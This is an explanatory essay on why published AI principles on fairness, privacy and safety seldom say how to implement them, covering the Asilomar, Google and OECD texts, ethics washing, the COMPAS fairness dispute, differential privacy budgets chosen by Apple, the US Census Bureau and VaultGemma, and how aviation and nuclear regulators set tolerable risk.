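# Why AI principles on fairness, safety and privacy rarely say how to carry them out, and how far frontier-model safety commitments go further

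## The AI principles of 2016 to 2019, and how to tell a principle from a specification

AI principles are statements of the values that people who build or use AI should respect. Most include fairness, safety and privacy, usually alongside transparency and accountability. Companies, governments, universities, trade unions and professional societies began issuing them in large numbers around 2016 and still do so; the Dumfries House Principles, for example, date from late 2026. Few of these texts have legal force, and few tell an engineer or a manager what to do differently.

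A principle is a statement of a value that AI should respect, such as fairness, and doesn't mention any particular act. A commitment is a public promise by a named organisation to do something or to refrain from it. It is voluntary if no law requires the organisation to make it, though it may have legal consequences later, for instance because consumer law forbids companies to deceive their customers. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability of its time. Since 2023, developers of frontier models have made the most detailed voluntary commitments in the field. The principles of the 2010s covered AI of every kind, from spam filters to medical diagnosis.

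### Six questions

A principle differs from a specification by degree, and six questions help to gauge the difference: who must act, what they must do, when they must do it, by what measure anyone can tell whether they have done it, who checks, and what happens if they fail. Two invented sentences that a chatbot company might publish illustrate this.

| Question | "We protect privacy" | "We delete chat logs after 30 days, and an outside auditor checks yearly" |
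|---|---|---|
| Who must act? | The company; no team or officer | The company; no team or officer |
| What must they do? | No act | Delete chat logs |
| When? | No time | 30 days after the chat |
| By what measure? | None | Whether any log older than 30 days remains |
| Who checks? | Nobody | An outside auditor, once a year |
| What follows a failure? | Nothing | Nothing |

An engineer can write a deletion program from the second sentence, and a customer who finds a 45-day-old log knows that the company broke its promise. No such discovery could refute the first sentence, because a company could encrypt its logs, keep them forever, train new models on them and still claim to protect privacy.

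The second sentence has gaps too. It is unclear whether "delete" covers backups and whether the auditor reports to the public or only to management. The company also hasn't promised to do anything if the auditor finds old logs. And a specific promise isn't necessarily a good one. A company could keep this promise even if it sold every log on day 29 and deleted it on day 30.

### Asilomar, Google and the OECD

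The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit focused on large-scale risks from technology, held a conference for leading AI researchers and company representatives at Asilomar, California, in January 2017. Beforehand, the organisers condensed existing reports on AI into a draft list of principles and surveyed the attendees about it. At the conference, small groups reworked the list, sometimes writing several competing versions of one principle, and the organisers polled everyone on each version. At least 90% of participants supported each of the 23 principles on the final list, according to the institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017). It is easier to get that many people to agree on a value than on a procedure for carrying it out.

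The sixth of the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) is that "AI systems should be safe and secure throughout their operational lifetime ...". Of the six questions, this clearly answers only "when". It places the duty on AI systems, which cannot bear one, and not on any developer, owner or user. "Verifiably" suggests that safety should be measured, but whoever decides what is feasible can waive that requirement. The principle names no one to check compliance and sets no consequence for failure.

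Toby Walsh, an AI researcher who signed the Asilomar principles, called them "just a start" (quoted in Conn, 2017, *Can We Ensure Privacy in the Era of Big Data?*). Hibbard (2017), in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, objected that they asked for transparency only about the causes of harm and about judicial decisions. He thought this was much too narrow for a technology that would alter human life as a whole.

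Google's principles came out of a labour dispute. The company had supplied AI to Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage. Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, reported that thousands of employees petitioned the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the work in April 2018, and that dozens resigned the next month. Digital Trends gave the number of signatures as more than 4,000 and added that Google had reportedly agreed not to renew the contract. On 7 June Pichai published seven principles and a list of applications that the company would not pursue.

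Pichai introduced Google's principles as "concrete standards" that would govern research, products and business decisions. On fairness, Google wrote, "We will seek to avoid unjust impacts on people". This wording does give Google the duty, but only a duty to try, so Google could fail indefinitely without breaking its word. Google listed the characteristics that most concerned it, including race, gender and income. It conceded that distinguishing fair from unfair bias is not always simple and differs across cultures, but gave no method for doing so. It also set no deadline, appointed no one to check compliance and specified no consequence for failure.

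Google's list of excluded applications was a different kind of statement from its principles. Google said it would not design or deploy weapons, or other technologies whose principal purpose is to injure people or directly facilitate injury. It also ruled out surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms", technology whose purpose conflicts with human rights or established international law, and anything likely to cause overall harm. The last exclusion was weak, because Google reserved the right to proceed where it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. The weapons clause was much firmer, because it committed a named company to not doing a specific thing and had no expiry date. But it did not clearly cover the work that had caused the protest, which was software that picks out objects in drone video. That software is not a weapon, and whether it "directly" facilitates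 injury depends on what the military does with the result. Google said in the same post that it would continue working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, and search and rescue.

Governments followed in May 2019 through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy democracies that drafts common policy standards. Forty-two countries adopted its principles at the outset (AIhub, *Forty two countries adopt new OECD principles on artificial intelligence*, 2019), and G20 leaders welcomed a set drawn from them a month later. On safety, the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) calls for AI systems that "do not pose unreasonable safety risk" in normal use, foreseeable use or misuse, or other adverse conditions.

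The OECD's drafters came somewhat nearer to a specification than the Asilomar participants had. They defined "AI actors", the people who must act, as everyone with an active part in the life of an AI system, including those who deploy or operate it. They said these actors should keep records of datasets and decisions so that others can trace a result, and should manage risk systematically at each phase of a system's life. But the definition covers everyone from the data collector to the hospital using the product, so it is unclear which of them must keep the records. The test for a safety risk is whether it is "unreasonable", and the drafters qualified the duties with phrases such as "appropriate to the context" and "consistent with the state of art".

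The OECD principles provide only limited checks on whether they are carried out. An OECD committee had to report on implementation after five years, but the report covered the conduct of countries, and the committee had no mandate to inspect companies. A country that fails to follow the principles breaks no legal obligation, because the OECD classes its Recommendations as not legally binding. They are political commitments, and the adhering countries are expected to do their best.

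### What the surveys counted

New sets of AI principles were "coming in waves" in early 2018, Jessica Fjeld of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center recalled in the center's *Jessica Fjeld on a New Berkman Klein Study of AI Ethical Principles* (2020). Several groups of researchers began counting what they contained.

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, found 84 documents, 88% of them from after 2016. They tagged passages in each text with terms such as "equity", "redress" or "safety", then grouped the tags under eleven headings. No heading applied to all 84 documents, and the most common, transparency, applied to 73. Hagendorff (2019), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, chose 21 texts for their prominence in international debate (22 in the 2020 journal version) and counted an issue only if the text discussed it explicitly, with an allowance for very short documents. Fjeld and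 colleagues examined 36 documents in *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020) and sorted their contents into eight themes.

| Survey | Documents | Fairness | Privacy | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobin and colleagues | 84 | 81% | 56% | 71%, within "non-maleficence" (doing no harm) |
| Hagendorff | 21 | 81% | 81% | 71% |
| Fjeld and colleagues | 36 | 100% | 97% | 81% |

The agreement on fairness is clear. The figures for privacy range from 56% to 97%, which shows how much such figures depend on which documents the researchers picked and what they counted as a mention.

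*Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023) is the largest of these surveys and the source of the percentages for Fjeld's study. The team merged two public inventories of guidelines and searched the web for more, until they had 200 documents from 37 countries in five languages. Team members each read and coded a share, and one person then went through the whole set to keep the coding consistent. Of the 200 documents, 129 appeared between 2017 and 2019, including 61 in 2018 alone, which confirms Fjeld's memory.

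Corrêa and colleagues also found that almost all the documents (96%) contained norms, meaning statements of what people should do or value. Only 2%, about four documents, contained practical tools for applying the norms, such as a self-assessment questionnaire or an algorithm for reducing bias. Some 98% were guidance without legal obligation, and even among the texts written by governments, fewer than one in five proposed binding rules. The team counted only tools as "practical", so the 2% would exclude a document that set a clear duty and a deadline but provided no tool.

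Hagendorff applied a different test and reached a similar result. Only two of the 21 guidelines gave any technical explanation of how to build the values into a system, and both explanations were sparse. Hagendorff found no notes on technical implementation in Microsoft's 75-word list, or even in the first edition of *Ethically Aligned Design*, by the engineers' association IEEE, which ran to more than 108,000 words.

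On the first of the six questions, Jobin and colleagues found that 13 of the 84 documents they reviewed did not specify an audience, and another 27 addressed several groups at once. Only 24 were directed at the issuer's own members, employees or immediate circle, the people an organisation can most easily instruct.

### One word, several demands

Jobin and colleagues placed 81% of the documents they read under "justice and fairness", a heading that covered many different demands. Some authors meant the removal of unwanted bias from data and models. Others meant diversity, equality, the ability to appeal against an automated decision and obtain redress, or fair access to AI and a fair share of its benefits. Public bodies put particular weight on jobs. These demands call for different work by different people. A statistician can measure the bias in a hiring model, whereas an appeal needs an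 office with staff who have the power to reverse the outcome. A document counted towards the 81% if it touched on at least one of the demands under the heading, so part of the apparent consensus comes from how broad the category is.

The documents often left privacy undefined. Most of those that explained it meant data protection or data security, and a few linked it to freedom or to trust. Corrêa and colleagues take the sharpest contrast from Fjeld's study. A 2018 Chinese white paper on AI standards says that AI can be used to obtain more information about people than they have consented to give, and does not appear to treat this as a conflict with privacy. An Indian government discussion paper argues that the population must first learn enough about data collection to consent to it effectively. A survey can count both as texts about privacy, but an engineer who followed one would build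 a system that the other rejects.

Jobin and colleagues found the same problem with "responsible AI". Authors rarely defined responsibility, and they assigned it variously to developers, designers, institutions and industry. A few raised the possibility of holding the AI itself accountable, as one would a person. Proposed remedies also tended to depend on who proposed them. To achieve transparency, data protection offices and non-profit organisations mainly recommended audits, while companies mostly suggested technical solutions.

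### What general wording is good for

None of this makes general wording a mistake. In a 1995 article, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein described how people with deep differences can decide things together by settling on a statement and leaving the full theory behind it unstated. He called these decisions "incompletely theorized agreements". In some, people agree on a particular result but disagree about why it is right, as when a religious believer and a secular economist both want to protect an endangered species. In others, they agree on an abstraction, such as freedom of speech in a constitution, but disagree about which cases it covers.

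Two computer scientists supported the same Asilomar principle for opposed reasons. The principle is that, because there is no consensus, people should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI. Roman Yampolskiy, who works on AI safety, supported it because he thinks researchers should prepare for the worst case, a maximally capable AI. Dan Weld supported it because he thinks scientists should not make unjustified assumptions of any kind, but he complained that it seemed to imply an imminent danger of superhuman AI, which he regarded as a distraction from job loss and terrorism. The organisers would have lost the support of one of the two men if they had required a shared reason.

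The OECD principles use the second form more. The United States has no general federal privacy law and the European Union has a strict one, but American and European governments could both endorse "privacy and data protection" because the text left open what they require.

General wording can also cover many uses. In its 2018 post, Google mentioned spam filtering, sensors that predict wildfires, and the diagnosis of cancer. A rule to delete records after 30 days suits a chat log but could harm a patient whose doctor needs last year's scan. General wording can also remain useful as technology changes. The OECD's drafters wanted a standard flexible enough for a fast-moving field, and the five principles stayed in place when generative AI arrived. The OECD changed its definition of an AI system in 2023, and in 2024 it added, among other things, that people should be able to override, repair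 or shut down a system that risks causing undue harm. Countries use the principles to shape policy, according to the OECD, and the European Union, the United States and the United Nations have used its definition of an AI system, which is among the most exact passages in the text, in their laws, regulatory frameworks or guidance.

If an agreement is incomplete, somebody has to fill in the rest later. Judges do this for a constitution when they hear a case, decide what free speech covers and give reasons that bind later courts. Hardly any AI principles came with a comparable body, which the philosopher Brent Mittelstadt gave in 2019 as one reason why principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI. In practice, whoever was building the product decided what the principles meant, and this was often the party with the most to gain from a lenient reading.

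### Ethics washing and the missing red lines

Some critics thought the vagueness served a purpose. They used the term "ethics washing", modeled on "greenwashing", for the use of ethical language to look responsible and avoid binding rules. Ben Wagner, a scholar of technology policy, titled a 2018 essay on the subject *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation*. He was open to ethical codes but wanted them to have independent outside oversight and to state clearly how they relate to existing law, especially where the two conflict.

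Hagendorff made the same criticism. He argued that when companies write their own codes, they suggest to legislators that self-governance is enough, and this slows efforts to create binding law. Companies could also cite their membership of a body such as the Partnership on AI, which Amazon, Facebook, Google and others had joined, when calls for regulation grew louder. His argument rests on the companies' incentives, and he did not document a bill that failed because of a code of ethics. The companies' motives may well have been mixed, as the Maven protest suggests in Google's case.

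Testimony from someone who helped draft the principles is stronger evidence. Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher, sat on the 52-member expert group that wrote the European Commission's 2019 *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. He and a colleague were asked to draw up "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out altogether, which included lethal autonomous weapons and the scoring of citizens by the state. In *Der Tagesspiegel* that April, Metzinger wrote that other members, many of them from industry or friendly to it, pressed to remove first the word "non-negotiable" and then the red lines themselves. The published guidelines use the phrase "critical concerns". Metzinger called the result deliberately vague and described it as ethics washing, though he also thought it the best text of its kind anywhere.

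A red line, unlike a concern, specifies what an organisation must or must not do, so the group gave up some of its most specific content in exchange for agreement. Sunstein's account would predict this outcome, but a lobbyist would also have wanted it, so the outcome alone cannot show which explanation is right. The softer text did not permanently prevent legislation. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 prohibited social scoring, one of the uses on Metzinger's list, but left military AI outside its scope.

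On 4 February 2025, Google published a new version of its AI principles that dropped the list of applications it would not pursue, including its pledges on weapons and surveillance. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, wrote in a blog post that there was a global competition for AI leadership, that democracies should lead it, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on AI that, among other things, supports national security. In place of the list, Google promised appropriate human oversight and due diligence, in line with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

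An outsider who found a contract for a weapon could have shown that Google had broken its old weapons clause. To show that Google had broken the new wording, an outsider would first have to establish how much oversight is appropriate. The promise to avoid unjust impacts on people was untestable and had never prevented a contract. The weapons clause could have prevented one, but Google named no outside checker and no penalty when it made that pledge in 2018, so it only had to edit a web page to withdraw it.

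## 2016 to 2020: why agreeing on fairness, privacy or safety does not settle a design

People who agree that a product should be fair, private and safe can still disagree about how to design it, so some of the vagueness in AI principles had nothing to do with lobbying or public relations. Even if a company sincerely wants all three and gives its engineers all the time and money they need, the engineers have to make choices that people with the same values can dispute: which measure of fairness to pick over others that conflict with it, what numerical limit to set on how much the product may reveal about each person, and how much danger to accept.

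### The COMPAS dispute

Courts in many American states use risk scores to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. COMPAS, made by Northpointe (now equivant), is among the most popular tools for producing these scores. In Broward County, Florida, most defendants answered a COMPAS questionnaire when they were booked into jail, and the software turned their answers into scores from 1 to 10. Northpointe labels scores of 1 to 4 "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high". The county used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

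ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, concluded in its May 2016 investigation *Machine Bias* that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. As *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains, the reporters obtained two years of scores through a public records request and matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth. They treated each medium or high score as a prediction that the person would reoffend, then compared the predictions with what happened, counting anyone arrested for a new crime within two years as a reoffender.

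| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share who reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Of those rated medium or high, share who reoffended | 63% | 59% |
| Of those who did not reoffend, share rated medium or high | 45% | 23% |
| Of those who reoffended, share rated low | 28% | 48% |

ProPublica based its case on the last two rows. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been labeled higher risk, and white reoffenders were far more likely than Black reoffenders to have received a low score.

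Equivant's *Response to ProPublica* reanalysed the same data and rejected the charge of bias. It relied on the second row, where a medium or high score meant roughly the same thing for black and white defendants. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, by the criminologists Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, also defended the tool, after finding that a given score corresponded to about the same chance of rearrest in both groups. ProPublica replied that about 60% of the higher-risk predictions were right for both races, but that the mistakes fell mostly on black defendants.

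Northpointe and ProPublica both calculated correctly, but they measured different things. Northpointe measured how likely a person with a given score is to reoffend, which is what a judge reading the score wants to know. A defendant who is not going to reoffend wants to know the chance of getting a bad score anyway, and ProPublica measured that. No score can be equal on both measures for these two groups unless it makes no mistakes.

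### Why a score cannot be fair in every sense

The statistician Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that a single equation ties the two sides' measures together. It has four terms, each of which describes one group of people:

- *p*, the base rate, is the share of the group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who reoffend.
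- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool fails to flag.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool flags.

Take a group of *N* people. *Np* of them reoffend, and the tool flags a share (1 − FNR) of these, so it makes *Np*(1 − FNR) correct flags. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, which follows from the definition of PPV. Multiplying the two gives the number of wrong flags. All of them fall on the *N*(1 − *p*) people who do not reoffend, and dividing by that number gives the false positive rate:

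FPR = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, the last two factors match and the first does not, so the false positive rates have to differ. Suppose a tool has a PPV of 80% and an FNR of 20% in both of these groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Correct flags (80% of reoffenders) | 400 | 160 |
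| Wrong flags (one for every four correct) | 100 | 40 |
| Do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 100 / 500 = 20% | 40 / 800 = 5% |

An innocent person in group A is four times as likely to be flagged as one in group B. An engineer can remove this gap only by creating another. Cutting group A's false positive rate to 5% at the same PPV would limit the tool to 25 wrong flags and 100 correct ones in that group, so it would miss 400 of the 500 reoffenders. Alternatively, the engineer could let group B's false positive rate rise to 20%. The tool would then wrongly flag 160 people in group B in addition to the 160 reoffenders it catches, so a flagged person in group B would have a 50% chance of reoffending, compared with 80% in group A.

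Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan independently proved a similar result in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), for scores that express a probability, with no cut-off between high and low. They set three conditions. Scores should be calibrated within each group, so that 30% of the people given a 30% risk reoffend in either group. Reoffenders should receive the same average score in both groups, and so should non-reoffenders. All three conditions can hold together only if the data allow perfect prediction of who will reoffend, or if the same proportion of each group reoffends (equal base rates). With equal base rates, the simplest way to satisfy the conditions is to give everybody the same score, which would not help a judge distinguish between higher-risk and lower-risk people.

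Settling for rough equality does not help much, because Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if prediction is close to perfect or the base rates are close to equal. The proof covers any way of assigning risk scores, including a panel of experienced judges, so the problem does not come from using computers.

By ProPublica's counts, this arithmetic explains most of the COMPAS gap in false positive rates. If the tool had had the same PPV and FNR for white defendants as it had for black defendants, the lower white base rate alone would have put the white false positive rate at about 27%, against 45% for black defendants. The actual white rate was 23%. COMPAS could still be unfair, because the base rates count arrests, which depend on the police as well as on the person arrested. If officers arrest black people more readily for the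 same conduct, a score can predict arrests accurately and still pass that bias on to the court.

### Choosing a measure from the context

A reasonable reply is that nobody needs every kind of fairness at once, and that how a score is used often shows which kind matters. Chouldechova makes a version of this argument, calling fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". When a high score brings a harsher penalty, a false positive deprives a person of liberty, so there is a strong case for equal error rates. Federal probation officers use a different score, the Post Conviction Risk Assessment, to decide who should get help staying out of trouble. A false positive there does the person little harm, and the people with reason to complain are those the score wrongly passes over. In hiring or university admissions, an employer or a law may call for selecting the same proportion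 of each group. Chouldechova thought this measure, statistical parity, suited such cases but was hard to justify for predicting crime. New York City later adopted a comparison of selection rates for its hiring-bias audits.

The philosopher Brian Hedden went further in 2021, arguing that calibration is the only standard statistical measure that could be a requirement of fairness. In Hedden's thought experiment, everyone carries a coin with a known bias and is randomly assigned to one of two rooms. A forecaster then gives each person the exact chance that their coin will land heads. This treats nobody unfairly, yet the error rates will differ between the rooms if one happens to contain more coins that favour heads. This is a good argument against treating unequal error rates as proof of unfairness. It applies less well to COMPAS, because nobody knows a defendant's true chance of reoffending,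 and the groups' histories with the police do not resemble random assignment to rooms.

So context narrows the choice and sometimes settles it. But these arguments all depend on facts about whom a mistake harms and how the data was produced, and on weighing one person's claim against another's. The principle that AI should be fair provides neither the facts nor a way to weigh the claims. In Broward County, someone deciding whom to hold before trial would have had to weigh innocent defendants' liberty against the safety of potential victims, and a software company was in no special position to do that for the county.

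### Differential privacy

Privacy has a rigorous definition that fairness lacks, but engineers who adopt it still have to choose a number. Organisations used to protect people in published data mainly by removing names, blurring details or swapping records. Attackers learned to undo much of this by combining the published data with other data. In 2006 Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's record can affect what an organisation publishes. The organisation adds random noise to its results, and the number engineers choose, called epsilon (ε), determines how much.

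The formal definition compares two datasets, *x* and *x′*, that differ in a single record. *M* is the noisy method that produces the published result, and *E* is any set of results it might produce. Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues (2022), in *The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm*, state the condition like this:

P(*M*(*x*) ∈ *E*) ≤ e^ε × P(*M*(*x′*) ∈ *E*) + δ

Delta (δ) is a small allowance for results that break the limit. It has to be much smaller than one divided by the number of records, because a delta of that size would allow a method that publishes one randomly chosen person's full record. If delta is zero, one record can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε. An epsilon of 0 would make the published result independent of everybody's data, which would give complete privacy but make the result useless.

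The oldest technique of this kind, randomised response, shows what different values of epsilon allow. Stanley Warner proposed it in 1965 for surveys on embarrassing subjects. Each respondent secretly uses a random device that sometimes tells them to give the false answer to a yes-or-no question. The surveyor knows how often this happens and can therefore correct the total without knowing who lied. To achieve a given epsilon, people must answer truthfully with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε). The last column of the table assumes that an observer initially thought there was a 1% chance that a particular person's true answer was yes.

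| Epsilon | Largest likelihood ratio (e^ε) | Share of truthful answers | After a "yes", the 1% suspicion becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 10 | 22,000 | 99.995% | 99.6% |

Differential privacy has a parameter, epsilon, that limits how much a person's answer can reveal. If a system randomizes yes-or-no answers, an answer is almost pure chance when epsilon is 0.1 and almost certainly true when it is 10. Both settings satisfy the definition, so a company that says only that it uses differential privacy has told its customers very little about how well it protects their data.

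The definition limits how much a person's own record can add to what others learn about them, but it does not stop others from drawing conclusions about them from general patterns. If a study finds that smoking causes cancer, an insurer can raise a smoker's premium whether or not that smoker took part. Privacy losses also add up, so someone who contributes to two releases, each with an epsilon of 1, has a weaker combined guarantee of 2. An epsilon therefore means little unless one knows whether it covers one message, one day of use or a lifetime of data.

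### The epsilons that organisations chose

Apple uses differential privacy to learn things such as which emoji are popular. Each device adds noise to the data before sending it, so Apple never receives the true record. Apple's *Differential Privacy Overview* gives an epsilon, or limit on privacy loss, of 4 for each "donation" of emoji data, with one donation a day. The epsilon is also 4 for the suggestions that appear above the keyboard, with two donations a day, and 2 for data on which kinds of health information people edit, with one a day. By simple addition, five days of emoji donations come to 20. According to *Privacy Loss in Apple’s Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12* (2017), an early version of the system kept the loss per item within the usual range but allowed a daily loss above what theorists generally accept, and the total loss per device might have had no limit.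 Apple points out that donations carry no identifier and that it does not store IP addresses. This makes it harder to link one person's donations, a protection that epsilon does not measure.

The US Census Bureau must by law keep individual answers confidential, but it must also supply the counts that states use to draw electoral districts. For the 2020 census, it switched from swapping household records to adding noise set by differential privacy. Early test releases used an epsilon of 4.0 for data on people and 0.5 for data on housing units. After more than 600 trial runs, a Bureau committee raised these to 10.3 and 1.9 (Census Bureau, *New Demonstration Data Will Feature Higher Privacy-loss Budget, Satisfies Redistricting Accuracy Targets*, 2021). Data users still found the counts too inaccurate for small places, tribal areas and racial and ethnic groups. In June 2021, the committee settled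 on 17.14 for people and 2.47 for housing units, for a total of 19.61 (Census Bureau, 2021).

Raising the total epsilon from 12.2 to 19.61 multiplied the permitted likelihood ratio by about 1,650. For one person's record, an epsilon of 17.14 allows a ratio of about 28 million. This is a worst-case limit, and a real attacker might learn far less, but a limit that high rules out almost nothing by itself. The National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023) warns that the protection people actually get at such values "is harder to know".

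Abowd and colleagues, who built the Bureau's system, describe accuracy and privacy as competing objectives and say that policymakers should set the balance. They write that the aim is normally to get the most accurate statistics for a fixed amount of privacy loss. The committee mostly did the reverse, setting a minimum level of usefulness and asking for the least privacy loss that would achieve it. That approach is defensible for data that decide political representation, but a commitment to privacy alone gives no reason to prefer it.

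Google faced the same trade-off with a language model. Language models sometimes repeat passages from their training text word for word, including personal details. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a small model that Google trained from the start with differential privacy, capping the influence of every example and adding noise at each training step. The paper reports an epsilon of at most 2.0 with a delta of about one in ten billion. Given the first 50 tokens (words or word fragments) of about a million training passages, the model never reproduced the next 50, even approximately. All of Google's comparable models without this protection reproduced some.

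VaultGemma's guarantee covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens, roughly a page or two of text, rather than a person. The training mix could include a document up to seven times, and Sinha and colleagues state that repeated sequences count as separate units. Somebody whose address appears on fifty web pages therefore has a much weaker guarantee than the stated 2.0. The protection also made the model perform worse. VaultGemma answered 11% of the questions on a trivia test correctly, against 40% for an ordinary Google model of the same size, and was about as useful overall as unprotected models from five years earlier.

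| System | Epsilon | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Apple, emoji | 4 | One donation; one a day |
| Apple, keyboard suggestions | 4 | One donation; up to two a day |
| Apple, health data types | 2 | One donation; up to one a day |
| 2020 US Census, redistricting data | 17.14 | One person's record |
| 2020 US Census, redistricting data | 2.47 | One housing unit's record |
| VaultGemma | 2.0 | One sequence of 1,024 tokens |

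The middle column cannot be used to rank these systems, because Apple's 4 renews every day and the Census Bureau's 17.14 covers a full set of published tables. In each case, the organisation holding the data chose both the number and the unit.

A later American government has overturned the choice to use noise in the census. The Department of Commerce, which oversees the Census Bureau, banned noise from all new statistics in *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), an order that took effect on 4 June 2026. The Bureau must instead publish coarser figures, for example by rounding or by grouping ages into ranges, and may withhold figures only as a last resort. The ban does not change the published 2020 results but will affect the 2030 census, according to the Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026). The Bureau accepts that the permitted methods can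 reduce detail, especially for small areas and small groups. Beth Jarosz, a data expert quoted in Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026), warned that neighbourhood data were at risk and that figures for rural communities might become impossible to publish.

Supporters of the order can say that noise makes official numbers slightly false in a way that is hard to explain to the public. But the remaining methods can expose confidential data. If an agency blanks out some cells in a table, for example, an attacker who already knows one of them can sometimes work out many of the others. Johnson and Bowen argue in *Commerce’s Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis* that the order moves the Bureau back towards the standards of the 1980 census, which the Bureau itself had called insufficient after simulating attacks on them. In 2021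 the Bureau's acting director said that an epsilon of 19.61 struck "the best balance" between usable statistics and privacy. Five years later the department used similar language to describe a policy that allowed no noise, saying it was "firmly committed to striking a balance" between accuracy and confidentiality.

### The three parts of "safe"

International standards bodies define safety as freedom from risk that is "not tolerable", and risk as the combination of a harm's severity and probability. A claim that a product is safe therefore depends on which harm is meant, how probable it is and how much risk somebody has decided to tolerate. The OECD's governments specified none of these when they asked for AI that poses no "unreasonable" safety risk.

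Aviation regulators in Europe and the United States specified all three for large passenger aircraft. The worst harm on their scale is a "catastrophic" failure, one that would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. They measure its probability per flight hour and tolerate about one in a billion for each type of catastrophic failure. They derived this figure from accident records, which showed about one serious accident per million flight hours. Roughly a tenth of these resulted from faults in the aircraft's systems, or one per ten million hours. The regulators assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred ways to fail catastrophically and divided that rate equally among them. They tolerate higher rates for less serious failures, such as one in 100,000 hours for a failure that significantly adds to the crew's workload.

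In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a goal that a reactor accident should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of sudden accidental death. Americans had roughly a 5 in 10,000 chance of dying in an accident each year, so the goal allowed an added risk of about 5 in 10 million. Research alone did not give either industry its number. Engineers could estimate how often a pump would fail, but a public body had to decide how many deaths to accept. Anyone who disagreed could at least see the figure and challenge it.

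General-purpose AI makes each part harder. An aircraft has one job, and its designers can list the ways a fault might bring it down. OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model released in 2020, could draft a letter, write code or answer a medical question, and its developers could not list in advance what customers would ask. Even the unit of probability is unclear. One dangerous answer per billion questions resembles the aviation standard, but a service that handles a billion questions a day would give about one such answer daily. Many of the gravest harms also require a person to act on the answer, so their probability depends on how many people want to do damage and what else might stop them.

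Testing cannot easily supply the missing probabilities. To show with 95% confidence that a failure happens less than once in a million questions, a developer needs about three million test questions without a failure. That is affordable, but the result holds only if the test questions resemble the real ones, and somebody who wants a model to misbehave will search for the rare wording that works. Aviation has a similar problem with ordinary software. Two NASA researchers, Ricky Butler and George Finelli, argued in 1993 that no feasible amount of testing could establish a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours, which would take more than 340,000 years of faultless running. Aviation standards therefore require more rigorous design, review and testing where an error would have worse consequences, rather than assigning a failure rate to software.

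The difficulty arises largely because general-purpose models have many uses. A hospital can say what share of tumours a scan-reading program may miss, because the program has one task and doctors can check its answers against biopsies. Developers of general-purpose models lacked a comparable probability, so they later tried capability thresholds, which are based on what a model could help somebody do, regardless of how often anyone would do it.

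### When principles conflict

A design team that had settled each of these questions separately could still find that its answers clashed. Jess Whittlestone and three colleagues at the University of Cambridge argued in *The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics* (2019) that listing desirable things side by side hides such conflicts, and proposed that ethicists start from the tensions. One of their examples was using personal data to improve public services, which can reduce people's privacy and their control over their own information. They thought some tensions arise only because present technology is limited, and that better tools can ease them.

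Checking a system for bias brings privacy and fairness into conflict. ProPublica could compare black and white defendants only because the Broward County sheriff had recorded each person's race. A company that followed the usual privacy advice to collect no sensitive data beyond what its product needed could not have run the test. Leaving race out of the data does not prevent bias either. Kleinberg and colleagues note that a rule with no access to people's group can still treat the groups differently, because other facts, such as a postcode, may stand in for it.

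American lending law in the 2010s took both approaches to collecting data on race. Mortgage lenders had to ask applicants their race so that regulators could look for discrimination, while car lenders generally were not allowed to ask, so that they could not use the answer to discriminate. When the federal consumer finance regulator wanted to examine car loans for bias, it had to guess borrowers' race from their surnames and addresses, without asking them, and many of the guesses were wrong.

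Cryptography can ease this conflict. In 2018 Niki Kilbertus and colleagues described a system in which people submit their race or sex in encrypted form. A company and a regulator then jointly compute whether a model treats the groups equally, without either seeing anyone's answer. People still have to trust the system enough to disclose the information, and somebody has to choose which measure of equality to compute.

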